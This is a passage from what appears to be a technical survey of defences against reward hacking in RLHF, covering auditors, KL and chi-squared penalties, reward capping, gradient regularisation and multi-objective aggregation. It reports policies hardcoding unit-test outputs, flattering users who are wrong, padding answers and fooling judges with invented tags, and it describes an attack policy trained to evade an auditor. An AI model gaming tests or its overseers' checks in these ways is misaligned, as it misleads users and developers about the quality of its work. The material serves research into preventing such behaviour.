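Reweighting can focus the reward model on the most relevant old comparisons, but it adds no new judgements. If the policy has learned to write 600-word summaries and the longest summary in the data has 200 words, the reward model still has to extrapolate to score the longer ones, however the data are weighted. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method that adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. The method sped up training and improved true reward, but its preference labels also come from the original data.

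### Updating the reward model with a checker

For mathematics, a program can supply new labels at every training step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy and the reward model together. The reward model takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input, and estimates whether the solution is correct. After each policy update, *Cooper* updates the reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

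Cooper uses a rule-based checker to select correct solutions from the policy's outputs. On a test set, 96% of the solutions the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions because it often failed to parse answers in an unexpected format. Its rejections are therefore poor evidence that a solution is wrong. To get reliable incorrect examples, Cooper has an assistant model rewrite a correct solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, then uses the checker to confirm that the answer no longer matches.

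The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual results.

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters (%) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

For Qwen trained with a fixed reward model, the paper reports an average accuracy of 38.9%, but its five results average 29.2%. Both figures are far below the accuracy before training. Accuracy began to collapse around step 120, as the reward approached its maximum of 1, while Cooper's reward stayed near 0.5.

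The fixed reward model was 89.4% accurate on a benchmark of solutions, and Cooper's stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. Regular updates therefore prevented the collapse without making the reward model noticeably more accurate on that benchmark. But training with Cooper beat training with the checker alone by only about half a point. Cooper in this form requires such a checker, and developers who have one could use it as the reward and get nearly the same result.

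### Adversarial Reward Auditing

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the *auditor*, to recognise responses that exploit the reward model, which they leave unchanged. The auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and outputs a probability A that the response's quality is genuine. An attack policy learns to write responses that score highly and get past the auditor, and the auditor learns from these responses.

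The auditor's examples of genuine quality are responses that raters preferred and that passed a task-specific check. Its examples of exploitation are attack responses that score well above the preferred response to the same prompt. The method compares the internal representations of the preferred and attack responses with that of the rejected response, and favours attack responses that differ from it in a different direction than the preferred response does. This filter replaces human labels. Without it, the final policies exploited the reward more often, but labelling the exploits with task-specific measures worked no better than the filter.

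Once the auditor is trained, its parameters stay fixed and a new policy trains on the reward

R(x, y) · A^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3 depending on the task. With γ = 2, a response that the auditor considers 89% likely to be genuine keeps 79% of its reward, and one at 21% keeps only 4%. The formula needs positive rewards, because multiplying a negative one by a small number would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues compared the method with several others on three tasks. They measured how often the policy gave in to a user who wrongly disagreed, how long its responses were, and how often it gamed visible unit tests in coding, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Retraining on attacks" means adding the attack policy's responses to the reward model's training data instead of using the auditor.

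| Method | Gave in to user (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gamed tests (%) | Passed held-out tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Standard PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retraining on attacks | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The auditor nearly eliminated the rise in flattery from PPO and kept almost all of the gain in helpfulness. It reduced test gaming by about two-thirds, but the policy still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before training. Retraining on the same attack policy's responses helped less on every measure, so the auditor's advantage does not come only from finding better attacks.

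One reason may be that the reward model's internal representation contains information that its score discards. Among 1,000 high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine ones an average score of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89, while the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The auditor did less well in a separate evaluation, where it ranked a genuine response above an exploitative one about 82% of the time.

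Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually find ways around a retrained reward model, whereas the auditor keeps checking responses throughout training. But the auditor is also fixed during that training, so a policy could find ways around it too. Beigi and colleagues expect it to hold up because it has already faced an attack policy that tried to evade it. The auditor works best against the kinds of exploitation it was trained on. An auditor trained on flattery cut response length from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. An auditor trained on test gaming reduced test gaming to 19.6%.

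The task-specific checks may explain how the auditor could reduce flattery, which human raters often reward. If raters preferred a response that agreed with a user's mistake, that response could still fail an accuracy check and be excluded from the examples of genuine quality. Without such a check, the auditor has to rely on the raters' preferences, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy.

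## Capping the reward and restraining the policy

Ensembles, adversarial training and auditors are all meant to make the reward more accurate. Other defences leave the reward's errors in place and limit how much the policy can gain from them. Some restrict how much the policy can change, some cap the reward, and others weaken or redirect the updates that seem least reliable.

### What the KL penalty achieves

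The KL penalty is the standard restraint on the policy. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most developers who train on human preferences still used it as of 2026. The evidence that it improves the policy is weaker than its popularity suggests.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which developers could also achieve by stopping sooner. The researchers warn that these findings may depend heavily on training settings, but they switched the penalty off in their other experiments.

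*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge. Reward hacking, as measured by a much larger gold judge, was similar at every penalty strength tested from 0 to 0.1.

In *Correlated Proxies*, by contrast, the penalty made a large difference. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, as measured by a larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, and training with the best penalty strength raised it to 16.81. The two findings are compatible, because *Correlated Proxies* compares policies at the end of training, when the unpenalised policy may have gone far past its peak. A well-chosen penalty protects developers who don't know when to stop training, but it won't necessarily produce a better policy than stopping at the right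 moment would.

The penalty can also do harm. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts, and it accepts some hacks as well as correct answers. The optimal penalised policy makes every accepted answer more likely by the same factor, so it keeps the starting policy's ratio of correct answers to hacks. The penalty helps only if training without it would have reached a worse ratio. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), unpenalised training reached a better ratio, and raising the penalty strength to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

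### When the errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely. Their argument has four premises.

1. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error.
2. Among the starting policy's responses, the error has *heavy tails*. The chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, so enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.
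3. The true reward has light tails, so enormous true rewards are extremely rare.
4. KL divergence is the only restraint on the policy.

So for any target proxy reward and any limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, some policy within the limit reaches the target while its true reward stays close to the starting policy's.

Such a policy makes responses that score above a high threshold t occur with probability c/t. Each of these responses scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average proxy reward. If the starting policy produced them with probability q, the KL divergence from it is about (c/t) · log(c/(tq)). The table shows this divergence for a gain of at least 10 points, with q = t^(−3) in the heavy-tailed case and q = e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

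| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with almost no KL divergence by hacking less often but more severely. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce the divergence needed for that gain if the tail is light. True reward doesn't rise because the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero.

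If the error also has light tails, a small KL budget allows only a small gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit, so overoptimisation never occurs.

Light-tailed error can still cause problems if it isn't independent of the true reward. In one of their examples, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact except for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a true reward of 10 is far rarer than an error of that size, so almost every response with a proxy score above 10 is a mediocre one that the proxy overrates.

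Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with an open reward model, Starling 7B, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with high scores and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. By the same reasoning, the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found is alarming only if the starting policy has a realistic chance of writing it.

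Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao's policies got worse because the proxy's errors were not independent of quality, although they can't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models. Their theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them. But it removes one reason to trust the KL penalty, because a small KL divergence does not by itself show that the policy gained its reward through better outputs.

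### A stricter penalty on rare responses

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. For a policy that answers a single prompt, it is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average over responses y from π of [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) − 1].

A response that has become 1,000 times more likely adds 6.9 to the average in the KL divergence and 999 to the average in χ². One that has become a million times more likely adds 13.8 and 999,999. The construction of Kwa and colleagues no longer works with χ², which rises in the heavy-tailed example from about 100,000 at t = 1,000 to about 10 million at t = 100,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family whose second-order member is log(1 + χ²). A fixed Rényi budget keeps average proxy reward bounded for a class that includes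 many heavy-tailed rewards. A tail of t^(−3) is too heavy for that class, but a fixed χ² budget still bounds the average reward because the reward's variance is finite.

The chi-squared penalty also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the starting policy's behaviour, and measure both gains in standard deviations over that behaviour. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

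With r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 5, true reward must rise by at least 0.35. If χ² is 9 instead, the bound is negative, so true reward might fall. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy for the worst reward function that has the same correlation with the proxy. Its bound is slightly tighter, giving 0.40 instead of 0.35 when χ² = 5.

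The guarantee covers specification error as well as estimation error, because r compares the proxy with the true reward itself. For the same reason, developers can't measure r directly. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values, kept the one with the best worst-case result, and acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r.

For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

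μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(situation s and action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A penalty on actions alone can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward included the cost of insulin, and a policy that gave slightly less of it at each step let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The starting policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, and the chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward itself.

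For a chatbot that answers one prompt, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, so only the change from KL to chi-squared matters. In the language experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. The KL result varied by 0.27 between random seeds, so the 0.13 gap is too small to favour either penalty.

Nobody can compute the occupancy ratio exactly in large environments, so a second network estimates it by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so the policy still visited situations that the starting policy never reached. Training the network for longer made these visits much rarer.

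### Preference As Reward

A ceiling on the reward limits what any single response can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a smooth ceiling called Preference As Reward, or PAR. The starting policy writes a reference response y_ref to the same prompt, and the policy in training receives

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

averaged over several references if there are more than one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference.

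With PAR, a response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993, and one that scores 10 points higher gets 0.99995. The first 5 points add 0.493 to the reward and the next 5 add 0.0066, whereas with the raw score both steps would add the same amount. A policy that already scores 5 points above the reference therefore gains almost nothing by finding a way to score 10 points above it.

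The ceiling also prevents a policy from gaining much by hacking rarely but severely. A response that the policy writes 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to its average reward, however high the raw score. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a capped reward can fail to reflect what designers want. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

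PAR doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, so if the reward model favours padded answers, training still rewards padding until the policy's lead is large. The case for PAR is that high scores carry little information anyway. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's implied preferences with the judgments of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed fairly well up to a preference of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. Above that, higher scores did not reliably indicate better responses.

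They tested PAR by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores had a length-controlled win rate of 0.1% against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2. PAR reached 70.8%, rescaling rewards to lie between the lowest and highest seen so far reached 67.0%, and WARM reached 60.7%. ODIN had a win rate of zero, and its answers were about four times as long as the starting policy's. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average also gave a win rate of zero, probably because the upper limit rises with the policy's scores.

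These figures come from the end of a run with a weak KL penalty of 0.005, so they mostly measure how much of the later fall each method avoided. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the best policy reached during training. Its practical advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, and developers can use the levelling-off of the reward to decide when to stop, without needing a gold judge.

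Part of PAR's benefit is specific to PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Extreme rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. GRPO has no critic, and PAR helped less there. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO ended with a win rate of about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, and with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PAR did slightly worse than the raw score. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also reduce PAR's benefit. If four responses score 8, 8, 8 and 10 points above the reference, their PAR rewards differ by only 0.0003, but the division can scale this difference back up to a full-sized advantage.

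### Gradient regularisation

A policy can also avoid some of the reward's errors if training steers it towards regions where the reward is more accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy would make its reward drop steeply. Their argument has three steps:

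1. Penalising steep gradients during training leads to flat peaks, where the average reward hardly changes if the policy's parameters change a little.
2. On a flat peak, similar responses tend to get similar rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a large jump in the proxy must be an error. Avoiding such jumps therefore keeps the policy where the proxy is more accurate.

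Training maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the method computes the gradient twice, at the current parameters and a small step away. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when writing the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

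The researchers first looked for the predicted link in *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current one. In each cycle of a run with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient shrank once the reward levelled off, and the reward model then became more accurate on the policy's responses. Resets raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the KL penalty did not match this, although in theory i rounds of resets lead to the same best policy as dividing the penalty strength by i.

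They then compared resets with the explicit gradient penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Method | 0.5 billion (%) | 1.5 billion (%) | 3 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No restraint | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
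| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The researchers stopped each run early according to its win rate on the training prompts, so these figures are much closer to a measure of peak quality than the PAR results are. They suggest that gradient regularisation improves the policy at its peak and doesn't just delay its decline. The KL penalty also beat unrestrained training at every size, so its benefit here went beyond the effect of early stopping.

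The 1.5-billion-parameter figures are averages of three complete repetitions, each with its own starting policy and reward model. Gradient regularisation led most clearly when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of the three reward models, reference resets did slightly better. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the training preferences, so the comparison tests only estimation error.

On school mathematics problems with known answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without restraint against a language model judge fell from 37.5% to 1.9% accuracy. Smaller policies produced answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. The larger policy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. With a rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered a smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%.

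The theory assumes continuous actions, but language models output discrete tokens. The true reward can also change abruptly, since changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy might have flat peaks in the wrong places, in which case the method could encourage hacking. They did not observe any, but a steady preference for longer answers might produce one.

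In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions in which the parameters move change much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. They delayed reward hacking in mathematical reasoning by confining parameter updates to directions from a clean reference.

### Discounting updates that could easily flip

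*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces SignCert-PO, which evaluates each response separately. If the reward model gets the sign of a response's advantage wrong, GRPO can reinforce a response it should discourage, so SignCert-PO measures how much the reward model would have to change for the sign to flip.

Let h be the reward model's internal representation of a response and w the weights that turn it into a score. If A is the response's reward minus the group's average, and h̄ is the average representation in the group, the smallest change to w that flips the sign of A has size

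Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method then multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error in w that the developers want to guard against. For example, two responses that each have an advantage of 0.6, at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average representation, have Δ values of 0.3 and 0.06. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps two-thirds of its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −0.67, so training discourages it even though the reward model rated it above average. The researchers deliberately set ε so that a chosen share of each batch, 40% in one set of runs, gets a negative multiplier.

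The paper compared SignCert-PO with three other defences, including an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement. Ordinary training used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Task and policy | Starting policy (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Best of three other defences (%) | SignCert-PO (%) |
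|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it did no better than ordinary training, and a method that changes how the reward model is trained came first by a wide margin. The researchers used the gold judge to choose every method's hyperparameters, which developers without one could not do.

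With the smallest policy, gold reward was higher at the end of training with SignCert-PO than at the peak of the ordinary run, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have matched it. The benefit shrank as the reward model was trained on more comparisons.

SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut the penalty strength from 0.01 to 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without their method. SignCert-PO also depends on the reward model's errors being fragile. If a reward model has learned a strong preference for padding, a small change to its weights won't flip the sign of a padded answer's advantage, and SignCert-PO will leave most of that advantage in place.

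## Why several objectives might be harder to exploit, and how they are combined

Caps on the reward and limits on the policy reduce the damage from errors in the reward, but they don't account for qualities the reward leaves out. Designers use several objectives to cover those qualities. They give each response a separate score, or *reward channel*, for each quality they care about, such as accuracy, brevity or safety.

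Several objectives differ from an ensemble, whose members all estimate the same thing. If raters judge only clarity, averaging more reward models trained on their judgements adds no information about accuracy, but a separate reward signal for accuracy does, even if it is noisy. If ensemble members disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a high safety score and a low helpfulness score for a refusal to answer can both be right.

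### The argument for several objectives

The case for adding objectives has four premises.

1. A single proxy leaves out things that people value.
2. Optimisation sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out.
3. Adding a reward for an omitted quality removes the incentive to sacrifice it.
4. A response that exploits one reward seldom scores well on the others.

If all four premises hold, a policy trained on several rewards has fewer ways to raise its reward without improving its answers. The first is hard to dispute, since raters who overlook factual errors produce a reward that leaves out accuracy, but the other three need more support.

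*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a machine that optimises a proxy depending on only some of the attributes of the world that people value. All the attributes draw on a limited resource. If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and use the freed resource to increase the proxy.

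Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two together, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls toward 14.1 as revenue and engagement approach 7.07 and the other two approach zero. Gold-judge experiments show a similar rise and fall, but here the cause is specification error, because the proxy measures revenue and engagement perfectly but omits diversity and well-being.

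The third premise holds only in part. If the proxy also counts well-being, final utility is 17.3 instead of 14.1, but diversity still falls to zero. Utility reaches 20 and stays there only if the proxy counts every attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more pessimistic result for worlds in which any sufficiently large change is either impossible or undesirable. Even if the proxy omits only one attribute, optimisation ends with utility below any given level, however low, if that attribute can fall far enough. Since no list of objectives is complete, adding objectives can't by itself make unlimited optimisation safe.

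Language model training meets the theorem's conditions only loosely. Developers limit optimisation by stopping training or penalising KL divergence, and the attributes don't always compete. An answer can't be both very detailed and very short, but it can be polite with little loss of accuracy, so training only for accuracy is unlikely to make a policy rude. The argument for adding an objective is therefore strongest when the omitted quality conflicts with the rewarded one.

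Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies that don't require a complete list of attributes. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. The KL penalty is a crude version of this, since it discourages all changes. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it rewards whatever people currently value most per unit of the resource. In the example, this value is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the original proxy is good at first. When all four attributes reach 5, the values are equal, and the designers should stop or change the proxy. The guarantee covers only small steps, and it assumes that the machine never lowers an omitted attribute without using the freed resource.

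Rewarding a means to a goal can also lead an agent to pursue the means instead of the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with an intermediate state that is valuable only as a step towards its goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy reward for the intermediate state is even M/20, the agent earns more on average by staying in that state for ever. Rewarding a language model for citing sources, as a means to accuracy, carries a similar risk.

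The fourth premise fails when the channels share a weakness, which is also when an ensemble fails. If one language model scores every channel and scores a confident tone too highly, that tone may raise the score on each. Channels that reward opposing behaviours offer better protection. For example, refusing every request is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, but it scores badly on helpfulness.

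An exploit that fails on the other channels may still raise the combined score. If training simply adds the scores, a response that gains 10 points on one channel and loses 3 on each of two others comes out 4 points ahead. The fourth premise therefore helps only with a suitable *aggregation rule*, the function that turns the channel scores into the single number used in training. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that combining sound rewards can itself cause hacking, which the next section examines.

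### Four aggregation rules

Let r₁, r₂ and so on be a response's channel scores, each measured as its lead over a reference response on that quality. Four rules are common:

- **Weighted sum:** w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with weights that the designers fix in advance.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the scores.
- **Log-sigmoid sum:** log σ(r₁) + log σ(r₂) + …
- **Constraint:** maximise the average of r₁ while keeping the average of r₂ at or above a threshold θ. Training uses r₁ + λ(r₂ − θ), where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that changes during training.

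*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair of responses that shows how the rules differ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the balanced response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. The lopsided one has a 99% chance on one quality and 45% on the other. In the table, the lopsided response is very helpful but slightly more harmful than the reference. The weighted sum gives each score a weight of one half, and the constraint requires an average harmlessness score of at least 1.

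| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Harmlessness score | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| Weighted sum | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Minimum | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Constraint, λ = 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Constraint, λ = 1 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Constraint, λ = 2 | 4.59 | 2.19 |

The two responses tie under the weighted sum because the extra helpfulness exactly offsets the lost harmlessness. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.6 puts the lopsided response ahead, 2.68 to 2.20. Whatever the weights, a large enough gain on one objective can offset any loss on another.

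Taking the minimum rules out such trades, because only the lowest score counts. It requires all channels to share a scale, which is harder to arrange for different qualities than for members of an ensemble. It also gives no credit for improving any other score, so scores of 2 and 10 are treated the same as 2 and 2.

The log-sigmoid sum lies between these two. Since σ(r) is the probability of beating the reference on one quality, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of beating it on every quality, if the judgements are independent for any given response. That probability is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy therefore multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the lopsided one by 1.8, whereas with the plain sum of the scores it leaves the odds unchanged.

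The log-sigmoid also limits the reward for very high scores, as Preference As Reward does, but the two differ for scores below the reference. A response that improves from 10 points below the reference to 5 points below gains about 5 points under the log-sigmoid and only 0.007 under Preference As Reward, so the log-sigmoid keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst answers.

### Testing the log-sigmoid sum

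Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's comparison data, then trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO at many KL penalty strengths. A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons but not used to train the policy, scored the responses. A response counted as a win only if it beat the starting policy's median response on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum had a higher win rate than the best of nine weighted sums. This was true even near the starting policy, where there was little hacking, which suggests that requiring both qualities helped. Far from the starting policy, the weighted sum's win rate fell and the gap became much wider.

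The experiment thus measured reward hacking, although a judge trained on the same comparisons can detect only estimation error. The researchers also counted shortcuts in separate runs that each used a single reward. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores wrote many lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a professional. The log-sigmoid made both shortcuts much less common.

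Those runs had only one objective, so the reduction came from the transformation rather than from having several rewards. It also depended on the choice of reference. The log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt did worse than the raw score. For harmlessness alone, the reference was the score of a stock refusal, and for helpfulness alone, it was the score that 85% of the starting policy's responses fell below. In the combined runs, the references balanced the two objectives in place of the weights, because an objective with a low reference soon stops adding much reward and training then focuses on the other.

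### How the multiplier moves

A Lagrange multiplier lets training find the weight on a constrained channel. After each update of the policy, the algorithm measures the average score r₂ on that channel and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(θ − average r₂)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy meets it with room to spare. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, in which some channels keep fixed weights and others have multipliers.

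Suppose the policy can write only the two responses in the table, with θ = 1 and η = 0.5. At λ = 0 it writes the lopsided response, whose harmlessness score of −0.2 is 1.2 below the threshold, so λ rises to 0.6. The lopsided response still has the higher reward, so λ rises again to 1.2. The balanced response now has the higher reward, and the policy switches to it. Its harmlessness score is 1.2 above the threshold, so λ falls back to 0.6 and the policy returns to the lopsided response, after which it keeps alternating between the two. The average over the whole run meets the constraint, but the policy at any given moment may not.

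A KL penalty can stop this cycle by making the policy shift gradually. If the starting policy writes both responses equally often and the penalty strength is 1, λ settles at 1 and the policy writes each response half the time. In practice, training only approximates the best policy at each step. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual guarantee applies only to an average of the policies from the whole run, and that a large model's parameters can't be averaged in this way. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds its limit.

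Even when λ settles, half of the policy's responses are the lopsided one, because the constraint applies to the average and not to each response. Meeting the constraint also doesn't prove that the policy has the intended quality. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) trained a policy to maximise a learned safety score subject to a minimum learned helpfulness score. The policy's shortfall on helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to almost zero, but the paper measured success with the same learned scores, so the result provides no evidence about reward hacking.

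### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints specifically to prevent overoptimisation. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the intent matched, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of language quality and diversity as a proxy for true reward.

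When the researchers trained on either reward alone, true reward rose and then fell. They call the score at which true reward peaked the *proxy point*. The best pair of scores differed from the two proxy points because the rewards are correlated, and raising one also changes the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the results of all the runs and took its highest point as the joint target.

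Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while holding each reward exactly at its target. Because this constraint is two-sided, a reward's multiplier can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down if it overshoots. A one-sided version, which only requires each reward to reach its target, did almost as well, although the intent score drifted past its proxy point. Maximising the weighted sum with an upper limit on each reward did worse, probably because training became unstable.

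Both of the better methods ended with higher true reward than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The researchers allowed PPO ten runs to find good weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that important respect. True reward also held up better with constraints when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did the separate proxy points. The experiment measured reward hacking directly by tracking true reward through training, but it used only automatic measures, a small model and two rewards.

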